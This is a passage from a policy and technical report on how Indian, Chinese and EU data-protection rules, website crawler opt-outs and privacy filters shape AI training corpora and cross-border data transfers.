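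To apply the exemption for public data in India's DPDP Act to a whole corpus, software would have to work out whom each sentence describes, who posted it and whether that person had a legal duty to do so. A web archive records an address and a date, which rarely settle any of these questions. Name filters don't help, because a person's name looks the same in her own post and in a friend's comment. A cautious developer could keep personal blogs without comments, but it would have to drop most news, forums and reviews, as well as Wikipedia's biographies of living people, which volunteers write without a legal duty. Experts quoted in Storyboard18's *India's DPDP rollout still leaves AI training and bias in a legal* (2025) also say that third parties, not the people concerned, published much of the data that developers use.

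Some lawyers read the exemption much more broadly. The law firm JSA (2024) wrote that it allows unrestricted use of public data for training, including scraping, and the IBA article puts datasets scraped from public web pages outside the Act. That is right for the teacher's own post. The broad reading also exempts the friend's comment and the newspaper report because anyone can read them, but under section 3(c)(ii), the exemption depends on who made the information public. The wording therefore favours the narrower reading, under which a developer in India would need the teacher's consent to use the newspaper report. In Europe, a developer could try to justify using it under the balancing test.

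The question will probably still be unsettled when the duties take effect in May 2027. Darugar and Rajkotwala want the Data Protection Board to define "made publicly available", but FPF's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of India, Explained* notes that the Board can investigate and fine companies but cannot issue guidance or regulations. The Board can therefore interpret the phrase only in individual cases, and a general definition would have to come from the government or Parliament.

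The Act covers data used abroad only when the use is connected with offering goods or services to people in India. JSA observed that a foreign developer that trains on Indians' data but never offers the system in India may therefore escape it. Indian companies that handle foreigners' data under a contract with a foreign client are exempt from the consent rules, though they must still keep the data secure. For example, an Indian firm that labels French users' chats for a foreign developer would have no obligations to those users under the Act's consent rules, whatever the GDPR requires of its client.

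### The research exemption

Section 17(2)(b) is the other provision that can let developers use personal data without consent. It exempts processing necessary for research, archiving or statistics from the Act, provided the data is not used "to take any decision specific to a Data Principal" (the person the data is about) and the processing follows the standards in the Rules.

Those standards are fairly light. The researcher must act lawfully, use only the data the research needs, make reasonable efforts to keep it accurate and complete, protect it, delete it once it is no longer needed, and be accountable for all this. The Rules require government bodies to inform people when using their personal data to pay benefits, but researchers have no such duty. Neither the Act nor the Rules defines research or excludes companies.

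Darugar and Rajkotwala doubt that commercial AI training qualifies for the research exemption. They argue that research normally has a defined dataset and a clear objective, whereas developers build language models for use in many products. They also read the ban on individual decisions broadly, so that a developer loses the exemption if it can foresee that its model will rank, score or profile people. The developer would then need another legal ground for any data the public-data exemption does not cover.

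The developer can reasonably reply that it has met the condition on a literal reading. A company that uses a chatbot to screen job applicants makes decisions about them from their own CVs, which it feeds into the model. The teacher's blog may have helped train the model, but nobody used it to decide anything about her. That defence is much weaker if a school asks the chatbot about the teacher herself and turns her down because of what the model has memorised.

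The other conditions may be harder for companies to meet. A developer that keeps its corpus to train the next commercial model will have trouble showing that it still needs the corpus for research. A university group that trains a model on Indian-language forums and publishes a paper is in a much better position, at least until someone turns the model into a product.

### What the Indian government has said about training

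In August 2024 Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, told the upper house of Parliament that the Act and the older Information Technology Act apply to the scraping of public user data, and that companies must obtain consent. IAPP's *Scraping public data in India* points out that this contradicts section 3(c)(ii), and that Prasada did not explain how a scraper could send individual notices. The Tribune's *AI apps, AI models covered under latest personal data protection law* (2025) reports that IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw told the lower house in December 2025 that the Act covers all AI apps and models, and that anyone using a citizen's data would have to get consent. Neither answer changes the law, and a court would begin with the wording of section 3(c)(ii).

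The Indian government's policy papers leave open how the rules on consent and public data apply to AI training. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), by a committee that MeitY appointed, advise against a separate AI law for now. They suggest that copyright law may need to change to allow large-scale training while protecting copyright holders and the people in the data. According to JSA (2025), the Guidelines expect the rollout of the data protection Act to resolve how far training on public data is exempt and how consent for a stated purpose can work with AI. MeitY issued the Act's Rules later in the same month as the Guidelines, but the Rules resolved neither question. In February 2026 a government paper, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), called for an urgent review of the law, including how data protection principles apply to AI development.

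The industry body IAMAI has asked MeitY for a broader exemption. It wants the Act amended so that developers can train on public personal data, and wants them exempted in the meantime. The government will be able to grant the interim exemption without Parliament, because section 17(5) lets it suspend any provision for a class of companies during the Act's first five years. Section 17(3) gives it a narrower power to exempt start-ups from duties such as notice and erasure, but not from the need for consent.

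On 31 October 2026 MeitY launched a handbook on sharing data for AI training (Hindustan Times, *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy*, 2026). It applies the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), a government-backed design for controlled data sharing. The aim is secure collaboration that leaves institutions in control of their data, according to webindia123's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026). This could help a developer that wants to train on a hospital's records, but it does not address data scraped from the web.

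The Act has no exemption for journalism either, which affects the newspaper report on the teacher's blog. Business Standard's *DPDP Act lacks clear safeguards for investigative journalism* (2026) cites legal experts who worry about the Act's effect on public-interest reporting. In October 2026 the Digital News Publishers Association, which represents 21 media outlets, challenged the Act in the Supreme Court, arguing that the rules on notice, consent and deletion could obstruct investigations. Vaishnaw denied this, but Kumar (2026), in *DPDP Act does not curtail freedom of press*, reports that the government is open to amending the law. An exemption for journalists would let the newspaper publish the teacher's name but would not automatically let a developer train on the article.

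### Chinese law on information already public

China's Personal Information Protection Law offers more alternatives to consent than India's Act. In China, a company can use personal information without consent to perform a contract with the person, to manage staff under lawful workplace rules, to fulfil legal duties or to respond to a public health emergency. The law also allows reasonable use for news reporting in the public interest, an exception that Indian publishers want.

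When a company relies on consent, the person must give it voluntarily, explicitly and with full knowledge. The company must ask again if it changes the purpose, for example if an online shop wants to train a model on addresses it collected for deliveries. Sensitive information, such as health records or bank accounts, needs separate consent, which means the company must ask about that particular use instead of including it in its general terms. It must also have a specific purpose, show that it needs the data, and explain how the use could affect the person. For children under 14, it needs a parent's consent.

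Li (2026) reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that, since 1 September 2026, companies that hold personal information on fewer than 100,000 people have been able to use simpler notices and consent procedures. A company that fine-tunes a model on the records of a few clinics might qualify, but one that scrapes the web would quickly exceed that limit.

The main rule for web text is in Articles 13 and 27 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, which let a company use information "within a reasonable scope" if people have disclosed it themselves or others have lawfully disclosed it. The company must stop if the person clearly refuses, and it needs consent if the use would have a major effect on the person's rights and interests.

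If the teacher's blog were Chinese, the developer could probably use the newspaper report without her consent, because the newspaper published it lawfully, even though no law required it to. In India the developer would need her consent. Use of the friend's comment is less clearly allowed, since revealing somebody else's medical bills may be unlawful. The teacher's post about depression is both public and sensitive, and the law does not make clear whether she must still give separate consent. In China, unlike in India, she can tell the developer to stop using even what she posted herself.

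The law does not define "reasonable scope". Before it took effect, Chinese courts reached different results in two cases about commercial websites that had republished court judgments naming the parties. The Suzhou court accepted the republication but held that the company should have removed the judgment once the man named in it objected. The Beijing court sided with the website and gave more weight to the public's interest in open justice. Article 27 now adopts the Suzhou court's position on objections. Neither case involved training, where a company uses a post to build a product that the author may never have heard of. Models can memorise text, which weakens a developer's argument that it wants only the patterns in a post and has no interest in the author.

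China's Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, require a company to delete or anonymise personal information that its automated collection unavoidably gathers without the necessary consent. If that is technically difficult, the company may only store and protect the information. A scraper therefore can't defend training on such information by saying that collecting it was unavoidable.

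### Consent clauses in a recommended standard

China has also written consent into a technical standard for generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard counts both pre-training and fine-tuning data as training data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

Under clause 4.1.3(d), a provider that trains on what users type should have records of their authorisation. CSET's translation uses "should" here and "shall" in most other clauses. In standards, "should" usually marks advice and "shall" a requirement, but the sentence introducing this clause calls everything under it a requirement.

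Clause 4.2.3 requires providers to obtain people's consent before using any of their personal information in training data (a), and separate consent from each person whose sensitive information they use (b). Under a note elsewhere in the standard, providers also may not collect information from people who have refused permission, which gives a person's refusal the same effect as a website's robots.txt rule.

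In the translation, each part of clause 4.2.3 follows its consent requirement with "and comply with other circumstances as stipulated by laws and administrative regulations". The binding Interim Measures on generative AI use "or" instead, so a provider needs consent or another ground that the law recognises. "Or" is the better reading in law for the clause too, because a standard cannot remove a ground that a statute gives. Read literally, "and" would require consent even for information that Article 27 lets a company use without it, a condition that almost no web corpus could meet.

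The "T" in GB/T marks the standard as recommended. China's Standardization Law divides national standards into mandatory ones, which companies must follow, and recommended ones, which the state only encourages them to adopt. A recommended standard can still become binding if a law refers to it, a contract includes it, or a company publicly declares that it follows the standard. Otherwise, a regulator can't fine a company just for departing from it.

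The filing system gives the standard practical force. Under the Interim Measures, a provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. The introduction to GB/T 45654-2025 says that the standard supports filing, and its scope includes use as a reference by the officials responsible. A provider that ignores clause 4.2.3 may therefore break no rule but still struggle to get its chatbot on the market. This gives it a strong reason to follow the officials' reading of the clause, even if a court would prefer another.

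The Interim Measures exclude research and internal systems that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. The Personal Information Protection Law still applies to these systems, so a company training an internal model on personal information needs consent or another legal ground, but no filing office checks this beforehand.

### The draft ban for banks, and enforcement

Chinese financial regulators are considering a stricter rule. According to Li, the draft guidelines for banks and insurers would prohibit training on personal information, require a risk committee to approve high-risk uses, and require institutions to file deployments of external models with the CAC. A bank could not train on a customer's transactions even if the customer agreed. The effect would depend on which models the ban covers. Fraud detection models learn from customers' payments, so a ban that included them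 would be far more disruptive than one limited to chatbots. Banks could still use anonymised data.

CSET doubts that China will enforce the stricter measures in GB/T 45654-2025, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" among its AI companies. A company that waits for consent falls behind its less careful competitors. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek all helped draft the standard, which suggests that they expect its consent clauses to be tolerable. They may be counting on the exception for public information, lenient filing officials, or both.

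The Chinese authorities punish companies for misusing personal information. The law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover, and in July 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for offences that included collecting too much passenger data. In May 2025 a police-linked cybersecurity centre named the chatbot apps of Zhipu and Moonshot AI among 35 apps that had collected personal information unlawfully. It found that Zhipu's app had collected more than users authorised and that Moonshot's had collected information unrelated to its functions.

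These cases concerned the data apps collected from their own users, which inspectors can see by running the app. The CAC came closer to training data in April 2025, when it began a campaign against AI misuse whose targets included poor management of training data. In June it reported that more than 3,500 AI products had been dealt with and about 960,000 pieces of content removed, but these totals do not show how many cases involved training data.

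The clearest ruling on training without permission came in a private lawsuit, which the Beijing Internet Court decided in April 2024. A voice actress had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which passed the recordings to a software company to train a synthetic voice. The court held that the media company's copyright in the recordings did not entitle it to license her voice for AI, and awarded her 250,000 yuan. She won under the Civil Code's protection of a person's voice, not under data protection law. She could also recognise her voice in the product, whereas someone whose forum post is one of billions in a corpus usually can't recognise it in what a model produces.

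## How the rules change what is in a training corpus

The rules on consent, objection and public data affect a model only if they change the text developers train it on. A developer that follows these rules can remove text from a corpus in four ways.

| What the developer does | What leaves the corpus | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes a source | A whole website or dataset, including its harmless pages | A site's owner refuses AI crawlers in robots.txt |
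| Filters records | Words, sentences or documents within a source | Software replaces a phone number with a label |
| Honours an opt-out | One person's or one owner's material | A Facebook user fills in Meta's objection form |
| Withholds a data type or a product | Everything of that kind, often for one region | Meta's pause held back European users' posts from June 2024 to May 2025 |

Most published measurements concern website owners who block crawlers, usually because they want payment or visitors. These studies show how a corpus changes when text disappears, but they are only indirect evidence about privacy law.

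### How opt-outs change proportions

Suppose a corpus has 100 documents, 90 by group A and 10 by group B. If 10% of A's documents and 40% of B's are opted out, 81 of A's and 6 of B's remain. B's share falls from 10% to 6 out of 87, or 6.9%. The whole corpus shrinks by only 13%, so it is hard to tell from its total size that B lost 40% of its documents.

In general, if B starts with share s, and a and b are the opt-out rates of the two groups, B's new share is

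s(1 − b) / [s(1 − b) + (1 − s)(1 − a)]

The balance of a corpus depends on the difference between the groups' opt-out rates, so when a and b are equal, B's share doesn't change, however many people opt out. A developer could restore B's share to 10% by using its six remaining documents more often, but the content of the other four would still be missing.

The two groups could be speakers of different languages, or newspapers and shops. Researchers have measured opt-out rates for websites, but the audits below don't count objections by individuals.

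### Websites that refuse crawlers

*Consent in Crisis* (2024) was the first long-run audit of these refusals. It collected old copies of robots.txt files and terms of service from the Wayback Machine, a web archive, for the web domains behind widely used training corpora, and graded each file on a scale from no restrictions to a ban on all crawling. According to the summary in *terms.txt* (2026), robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost no text in April 2023 but more than 5% of tokens a year later, and more than a quarter among the most actively maintained domains.

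Terms of service restricted 45% of the tokens in C4, a cleaned-up selection from Common Crawl, far more than robots.txt did. The two often contradicted each other. A crawler can obey robots.txt automatically, but somebody has to interpret terms of service, so a developer that checks only robots.txt will miss most of the restrictions.

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that, by September 2025, 10.6% of the million most visited websites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's, while 4.0% blocked Google's search crawler. Among the thousand most visited sites, 25.2% blocked OpenAI's training crawler.

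Growth in robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers may be slowing. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites an earlier study that found an initial surge followed by slower growth, along with a small but increasing number of sites that invite AI crawlers. However, *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. These blocks operate on Cloudflare's network, so researchers who only read robots.txt files won't see them.

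Refusals mostly affect future crawls. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined the sites behind CommonPool, the image dataset in which Hong and colleagues found passports and résumés. It counted 353,000 robots.txt files with a rule for Common Crawl's crawler. The owners had probably added these rules after Common Crawl copied their pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the same pattern in FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational text from Common Crawl. More than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that were blocking Common Crawl by August 2025. Developers who train on the old snapshots still have that text.

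Commercial motives explain these refusals better than privacy does. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), about 75% of the sampled news publishers had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, compared with fewer than 10% of the top retailers, although retailers also publish customer reviews. AI companies send publishers few visitors in return for crawling their sites. According to Cloudflare figures from mid-2025, cited in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor Google sent to a site, while OpenAI's fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. Some newspapers, including *The Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde*, block other AI crawlers but admit OpenAI's because they have licensing deals with it. A publisher that blocked crawlers to protect the people named in its articles would have no reason to exempt a company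 that pays it.

Site owners can't easily refuse AI training without also refusing other uses of their pages. *terms.txt* reports that more than a third of the crawler requests Cloudflare could classify came from bots that serve more than one purpose. Blocking such a bot to prevent training can also remove a site from search results. Cloudflare has since introduced a robots.txt line that lets site owners state separate preferences for search, AI answers and training.

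### Which websites leave

News outlets with a good record for accuracy refuse crawlers much more often than others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied 3,668 outlets rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check and found that 55.4% of those with high factual reporting refused OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 8.4% of those with mixed reporting and 3.7% of those with low. Politically neutral outlets refused it more often (58.0%) than left-leaning (19.6%) or right-leaning ones (4.1%). *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites and also found that the reputable ones refuse crawlers more often, and that the gap is growing.

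The same tendency appears when researchers classify sites by audience. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used data on which sites American Democrats and Republicans had shared on Twitter. Of the sites that both shared, 18.5% blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with about 7% of the hyperpartisan sites on either side. In September 2022, before ChatGPT, the two groups of sites had blocked Common Crawl at nearly equal rates of 2.6% and 3.0%.

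The corpora have changed in the direction these rates would predict. In FineWeb, a large English dataset drawn from Common Crawl, the share of tokens from hyperpartisan sites rose from 27.7% in the 2020 release to 31.0% in the 2025 one, while the share from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti make no causal claim about these changes. As a rough check on the first, the formula above gives a rise from 27.7% to about 30.4% if hyperpartisan sites opted out at 7% and all the other text came from balanced sites, which opted out at 18.5%. Opt-outs could therefore account for most of the increase, but so could five years of changes in what people publish and in how Common Crawl chooses pages.

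FineWeb showed no decline in educational quality. The share that an automatic scorer rated as educational averaged 8.3% before 2022 and 9.7% since.

There is less evidence about how refusals change the mix of languages. A one-billion-token sample of Common Crawl's latest crawl had a similar mix to the popular web, but with more German. That comparison covers a single moment and doesn't isolate the effect of refusals, and the comparisons over time cover only English. If a language has only a handful of news publishers, a few refusals could remove most of its journalism from a corpus, and an English dataset wouldn't show the loss.

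### What the missing websites do to a model

To measure the effect on a model, researchers have to train two models that differ only in their data. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) did this with the FineWeb-Edu dataset in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* They trained one small model (1.5 billion parameters) on 100 billion tokens of the full dataset, and another on the same number of tokens after excluding every site that refused AI crawlers in January 2025, which removed 8% of the text. Across ten standard tests the first model averaged 42.5 and the second 42.8, so obeying the refusals did no measurable harm to general knowledge. When they also excluded 1,158 news publishers, another 4% of tokens, the average was 42.6.

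The model trained without the opted-out sites did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims written to mislead. A separate experiment gave a model a final stage of training with or without medical pages from sites that refuse crawlers. After 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the model scored 63.0 with those pages and 61.4 without them on questions from biomedical research, and 46.9 and 44.5 on claims about science and public health. After 100 billion tokens, the pages hadn't helped on the biomedical questions (57.0 with them, 57.4 without), so the size of the effect is uncertain.

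News probably mattered so little because other sites republish it. Excluding the sites that refuse crawlers reduced the share of documents containing a long passage from *The New York Times* only from 0.354% to 0.267%. Personal data has the same problem. If a recruitment site has copied the Lyon engineer's résumé, a robots.txt rule on the engineer's own site does not cover the copy.

The exclusions also increased the proportion of personal blogs in the dataset and reduced the proportions of news and science. Publishers' refusals may therefore leave a corpus with a slightly larger share of pages about people's private lives.

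Fan and colleagues provide the best causal evidence on opt-outs, but they tested refusals by website owners, not by the people whose data is on the sites. Their models were tiny by current standards, and their results don't show whether the gap grows with model size or with further refusals.

### What filters miss

Recall and precision measure the errors of a filter for personal data. Recall is the share of the personal data in a text that the filter finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are personal data. A filter with low recall leaves personal data in the corpus, and one with low precision removes ordinary text.

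The filters that need the least computing power rely heavily on fixed patterns. Microsoft's open-source Presidio combines such patterns with software that recognises names. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared it with four other detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, a group that includes health, religion, trade union membership and dates of birth. Two general-purpose language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 74% and 77%. They would probably find a smaller share in real forum posts, because invented records often state such facts outright, as in "Religion: Catholic".

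In April 2026 OpenAI released a filter for private data that is small enough to run on a laptop. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, list preparing training corpora among its uses and warn against treating it as a guarantee of anonymity. The filter looks for eight kinds of data: names, addresses, emails, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. It has no category for health, religion or politics.

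OpenAI's filter had a recall of 98% on a large synthetic benchmark. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) ran a stricter test on police reports from across the United States, counting a whole report as a failure if a tool missed a single item. Their own tool, which uses GPT-4.1 and which they refined for this purpose, left a name, a mention of race or a description of skin colour in only 3.3% of the reports. It did better than the leading open-source tools, including OpenAI's.

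A filter that removes names can have high recall and still miss a name in most documents. If it has a 95% chance of catching each name, independently of the others, it will catch all 20 names in a report only about 36% of the time. One remaining name may be enough to identify everyone else in the report.

Clues that identify a person indirectly are even harder to remove. *RAT-Bench* (2026) tested whether someone could still work out facts about a person from a text after an anonymisation tool had processed it. The tools rarely hid more than 20% of the previously discoverable facts, except for dates of birth and, in easy cases, race and state of residence.

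### Names from other languages

A filter makes more errors on some people's data than on others'. De Bourcy and colleagues wrote test sentences in which a phrase such as "this is my home landline number" comes just before the personal data. The filter found 95.6% of the items in English but only 79.0% in Hindi and 71.5% in Turkish. Korean had the highest rate of the eleven other languages, at 82.1%. The English figure may be too high, because the same document also reports 86.3% for what appears to be the same set of sentences, but that is still higher than the rate for any other language.

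*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) reports an outside evaluation of the filter on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, the filter scored 0.78 for email addresses and 0.40 for names. Email addresses have the same form everywhere, while names vary with language and culture. The filter scored only 0.04 for Persian and 0.03 for Ukrainian, but those tests used general text, where many names probably belong to public figures and so aren't meant to be removed. It scored 0.40 for English on the same kind of test, so part of the gap probably reflects worse performance in Persian and Ukrainian.

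These comparisons change the whole language of a text, so they can't show whether names cause the problem. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the same English-language hospital notes and replacing the names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers with ones typical of different language communities. The table shows recall for some of the detectors in the study.

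| Detector | US | Mandarin | Spanish | Hindi | French | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on US identifiers | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| ClinicalBERT, trained on US identifiers | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Llama 70B, prompted with examples | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| BERT, trained on all the others but not the one tested | – | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

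BERT is a small language model that developers often adapt to label text. When trained only on American identifiers, it missed one in four Bengali ones. Training on a variety of identifiers can fix this problem. As the last row shows, BERT then recognised almost all identifiers from a community absent from its training data.

The large Llama model did well without such training but is too slow to filter a whole corpus. It processed about 10 words a second on two graphics chips, so a trillion words would take more than 3,000 years. BERT processed about 2,000 words a second on a single chip, so a thousand chips could process the same text in under a week. Developers therefore have a strong reason to use small filters on whole corpora, even though these are the ones with large gaps between names.

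*Behind the Mask* (Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, 2022) found the same kind of bias in three older, ready-made masking systems. On customer-service text, their error rates were highest for names associated with Black and Asian or Pacific Islander people. Language models are more capable, but they also fail on ambiguous names, according to *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025).

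Text about people with unfamiliar names stays in the corpus and keeps more of their personal data, so these people are more exposed than others in it. This is the reverse of the opt-out example, where group B's text disappears and models learn less about that group.

### What filters remove by mistake

Filters also delete text that isn't personal. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) checked transcripts of online maths lessons that a data provider had cleaned with Presidio. The tool had missed 159 names and removed many ordinary numbers. Over 93% of the items it had marked as phone numbers were not phone numbers. A model trained on such transcripts would learn from sums with numbers missing.

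A privacy filter's precision can look low partly because of how a benchmark defines personal data. On a set of invented medical consultations, Uppala found that only 32% of what OpenAI's filter flagged counted as personal data. But de Bourcy and colleagues point out that this set labels only information about the person asking the question. If a woman describes her father's illness and the filter removes his name, the benchmark counts that as an error, although the GDPR would treat the name as personal data if he is alive.

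These studies measure what filters do to documents. None of them compared a model trained on filtered text with one trained on the original, so we can only guess at the effect on a model's abilities. Fan and colleagues' result doesn't show that effect either, because leaving out whole websites is different from removing names and numbers from sentences.

### Private messages reached through AI agents

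Several companies supervised by Ireland's Data Protection Commission have agreed not to train models on data that AI agents extract from private messages. An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a user, such as reading an inbox and drafting replies. According to the *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, the companies had planned to train on this data until the Commission told them that doing so would breach the GDPR.

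An opt-out would have worked badly here. If the engineer in Lyon emails a friend who has connected an AI agent to her inbox, only the friend may be able to opt out, because the engineer may have no account with the agent's developer and may not know the agent exists. Excluding private messages altogether protects both of them.

The Commission did not name the companies or say whether they will apply the commitments outside Europe. If they don't, future models could be trained on Americans' private emails but not Europeans', which would leave less informal writing in European languages in the training data. Researchers won't be able to make a before-and-after comparison, because the companies dropped the plan before carrying it out.

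Several companies also promised not to train on special-category data, such as the health records that an agent might open. This is harder than excluding all email, which a company can do by not copying it. To exclude health data, the company must first recognise it, using filters like those above. The Commission is still discussing this and other issues with the companies.

### China's 5% rule

In China, the recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets conditions on the sources of training data. Under clause 4.1.1, a provider must check a random sample from each source before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not collect from that source. After collection, the provider must check again, and if the share is over 5%, it may not train on any data from that source.

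An appendix to the standard lists 29 kinds of content that count as "illegal and unhealthy". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, pornography, several forms of discrimination, copyright infringement, and violations of privacy and personal information rights. A single 5% limit covers all of them, so a website can fail because of what it publishes about politics or about private individuals.

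Because of the limit, a small difference in the share of unacceptable content can decide whether a provider may collect a source at all. For example, suppose two forums have 1,000 threads each, of which 60 are unacceptable on the first and 40 on the second. The provider loses the whole first forum, including its 940 acceptable threads, but may collect the second. Clause 4.2.1 then requires the provider to filter all its training data with keywords, classifiers or manual checks, which would ideally remove the 40 unacceptable threads and keep the other 960.

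Chance also affects the result, because clause 4.1.1 sets no sample size. If 4% of the threads on a very large forum are unacceptable, a provider that checks 100 at random will find more than 5% unacceptable about one time in five. The definition of a source is also loose. It can mean a domain, a data supplier or an entire open dataset, so a hostile website could fail as a domain but pass as a small part of a large dataset.

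The standard's suggested filtering methods focus most on politics and discrimination. It calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each political or similar risk and 100 for each type of discrimination. It sets no keyword minimum for privacy or copyright, which it leaves mainly to classifiers, so its most detailed requirements concern censorship. Using classifiers for privacy makes technical sense, since a keyword can match a banned slogan but can't identify a stranger's medical history.

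A companion standard covers pre-training and fine-tuning data. CSET, which translated the 2024 draft, noted that "safety" in the draft included censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China. CSET had not found a public copy of the final version when it published the translation.

Under clause 4.1.2 of GB/T 45654-2025, a provider that needs foreign training data must ensure that it is "reasonably combined" with domestic data. As CSET explains, "foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, so a Chinese-language newspaper from Taiwan counts as foreign. The standard gives no ratio. The suggested test is whether the proportion within each batch of training data is reasonable, so a provider whose corpus is 80% foreign can't tell from the text whether it would pass. The clause also requires several sources for each language, which encourages variety but doesn't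 help languages with little text inside China.

The effect of these rules on Chinese models is hard to isolate. If a chatbot avoids a question about the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square, its developer may have excluded the relevant websites or filtered out the passages. But the same standard also requires providers to use safety as a main measure during training, to keep at least 90% of sampled outputs free of the listed risks, and to refuse obviously extreme questions, and any of these requirements could also lead the chatbot to avoid the question. To isolate the effect of the training corpus, a researcher would need two versions of the model that differed only in their corpus, as in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

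## Where data may be held, and what still crosses borders

A developer may have a legal basis for using every record in its corpus and still not be free to choose where it trains. Companies train large models wherever they have enough chips, often outside the country where the records are held. The EU, India and China all limit the movement of data, but with different kinds of rules.

Data localisation requires data to stay inside the country, while a transfer restriction lets it leave if certain conditions are met. A blacklist lets data go to any country except those the government has named.

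| | EU | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must some data stay in the country? | No | Payment data, and any data the government lists for the largest processors | Data held by critical infrastructure operators, and personal information held by very large processors |
| May other data leave? | Only on stated conditions | Yes, unless the government restricts the destination | Freely in small amounts, then on conditions that tighten as the number of people rises |

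Localisation law doesn't always stop copies of data from leaving the country. China requires a power company to store its customer records in the country but lets a copy leave after a government review. India's payments rule is stricter, because it allows storage only in India.

### European conditions for export

Personal data can move freely within the EU, so a developer in Lyon can train a model on it in Finland without further formalities. To send the data to most other countries, the developer needs one of the grounds in the GDPR's chapter on transfers. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country's protection of personal data is essentially equivalent to the EU's. According to Freshfields' *Rising risks and shifting rules for international data transfers*, countries with full or partial adequacy decisions have only 9.2% of the world's population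 outside the European Economic Area. India and China do not have adequacy decisions.

Without an adequacy decision, most companies use standard contractual clauses, Commission-approved terms that the exporter and the recipient both sign. The recipient promises to protect the data, but a contract between two companies doesn't bind the recipient's government.

That weakness was central to two cases that began with Max Schrems's complaint about Facebook sending his data to the United States. The Court of Justice struck down the Safe Harbor agreement in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020. Both times, the Court found that US surveillance practices fell short of EU standards for privacy and redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). The 2020 ruling, known as Schrems II, left the standard clauses valid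 but required exporters to check whether the law in the recipient's country would let the recipient comply with them, add protection if it wouldn't, and stop the transfer if no protection is enough. A Commission expert group has called these assessments "burdensome, costly and time-consuming", Freshfields reports.

Encryption is the usual extra protection. It works well for a backup that nobody abroad needs to open, but it is of little use for training, because the training software has to read the text. In its recommendations after Schrems II, the EDPB could not identify an effective technical measure for recipients that need readable data in a country whose government has excessive access to it.

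Data can also cross a border when someone opens it from abroad. In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could remotely open European users' data without adequate safeguards. Freshfields cites that fine, and a decision by the European Data Protection Supervisor to block transfers to India, as evidence that transfers to countries without an adequacy decision face stricter treatment. It still considers standard contractual clauses robust if the exporter documents its assessment well and the risk of government access is minimal.

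### The EU-US Data Privacy Framework

The Commission's third agreement with the United States, the Data Privacy Framework, has been in force since July 2023. It covers only US companies that join it and publicly commit to its rules. More than 3,700 companies were taking part in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). A European hospital can send records to a participating developer without standard clauses, but it still needs a legal basis for sharing them.

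Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework and lost on 3 September 2025. According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Protección de datos* (2025), the judgment confirms that the United States ensured adequate protection when the Commission adopted its decision. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025, and Duball reported on 19 November 2026 that the Court had not yet ruled.

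The notice of the appeal, *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists four grounds. Two concern the Data Protection Review Court, the US body that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance. Latombe argues that its judges are not sufficiently protected from the government and that the court was not properly established by law. He also objects that US agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or an independent authority, and that the President can secretly update the list of purposes for which they may do so.

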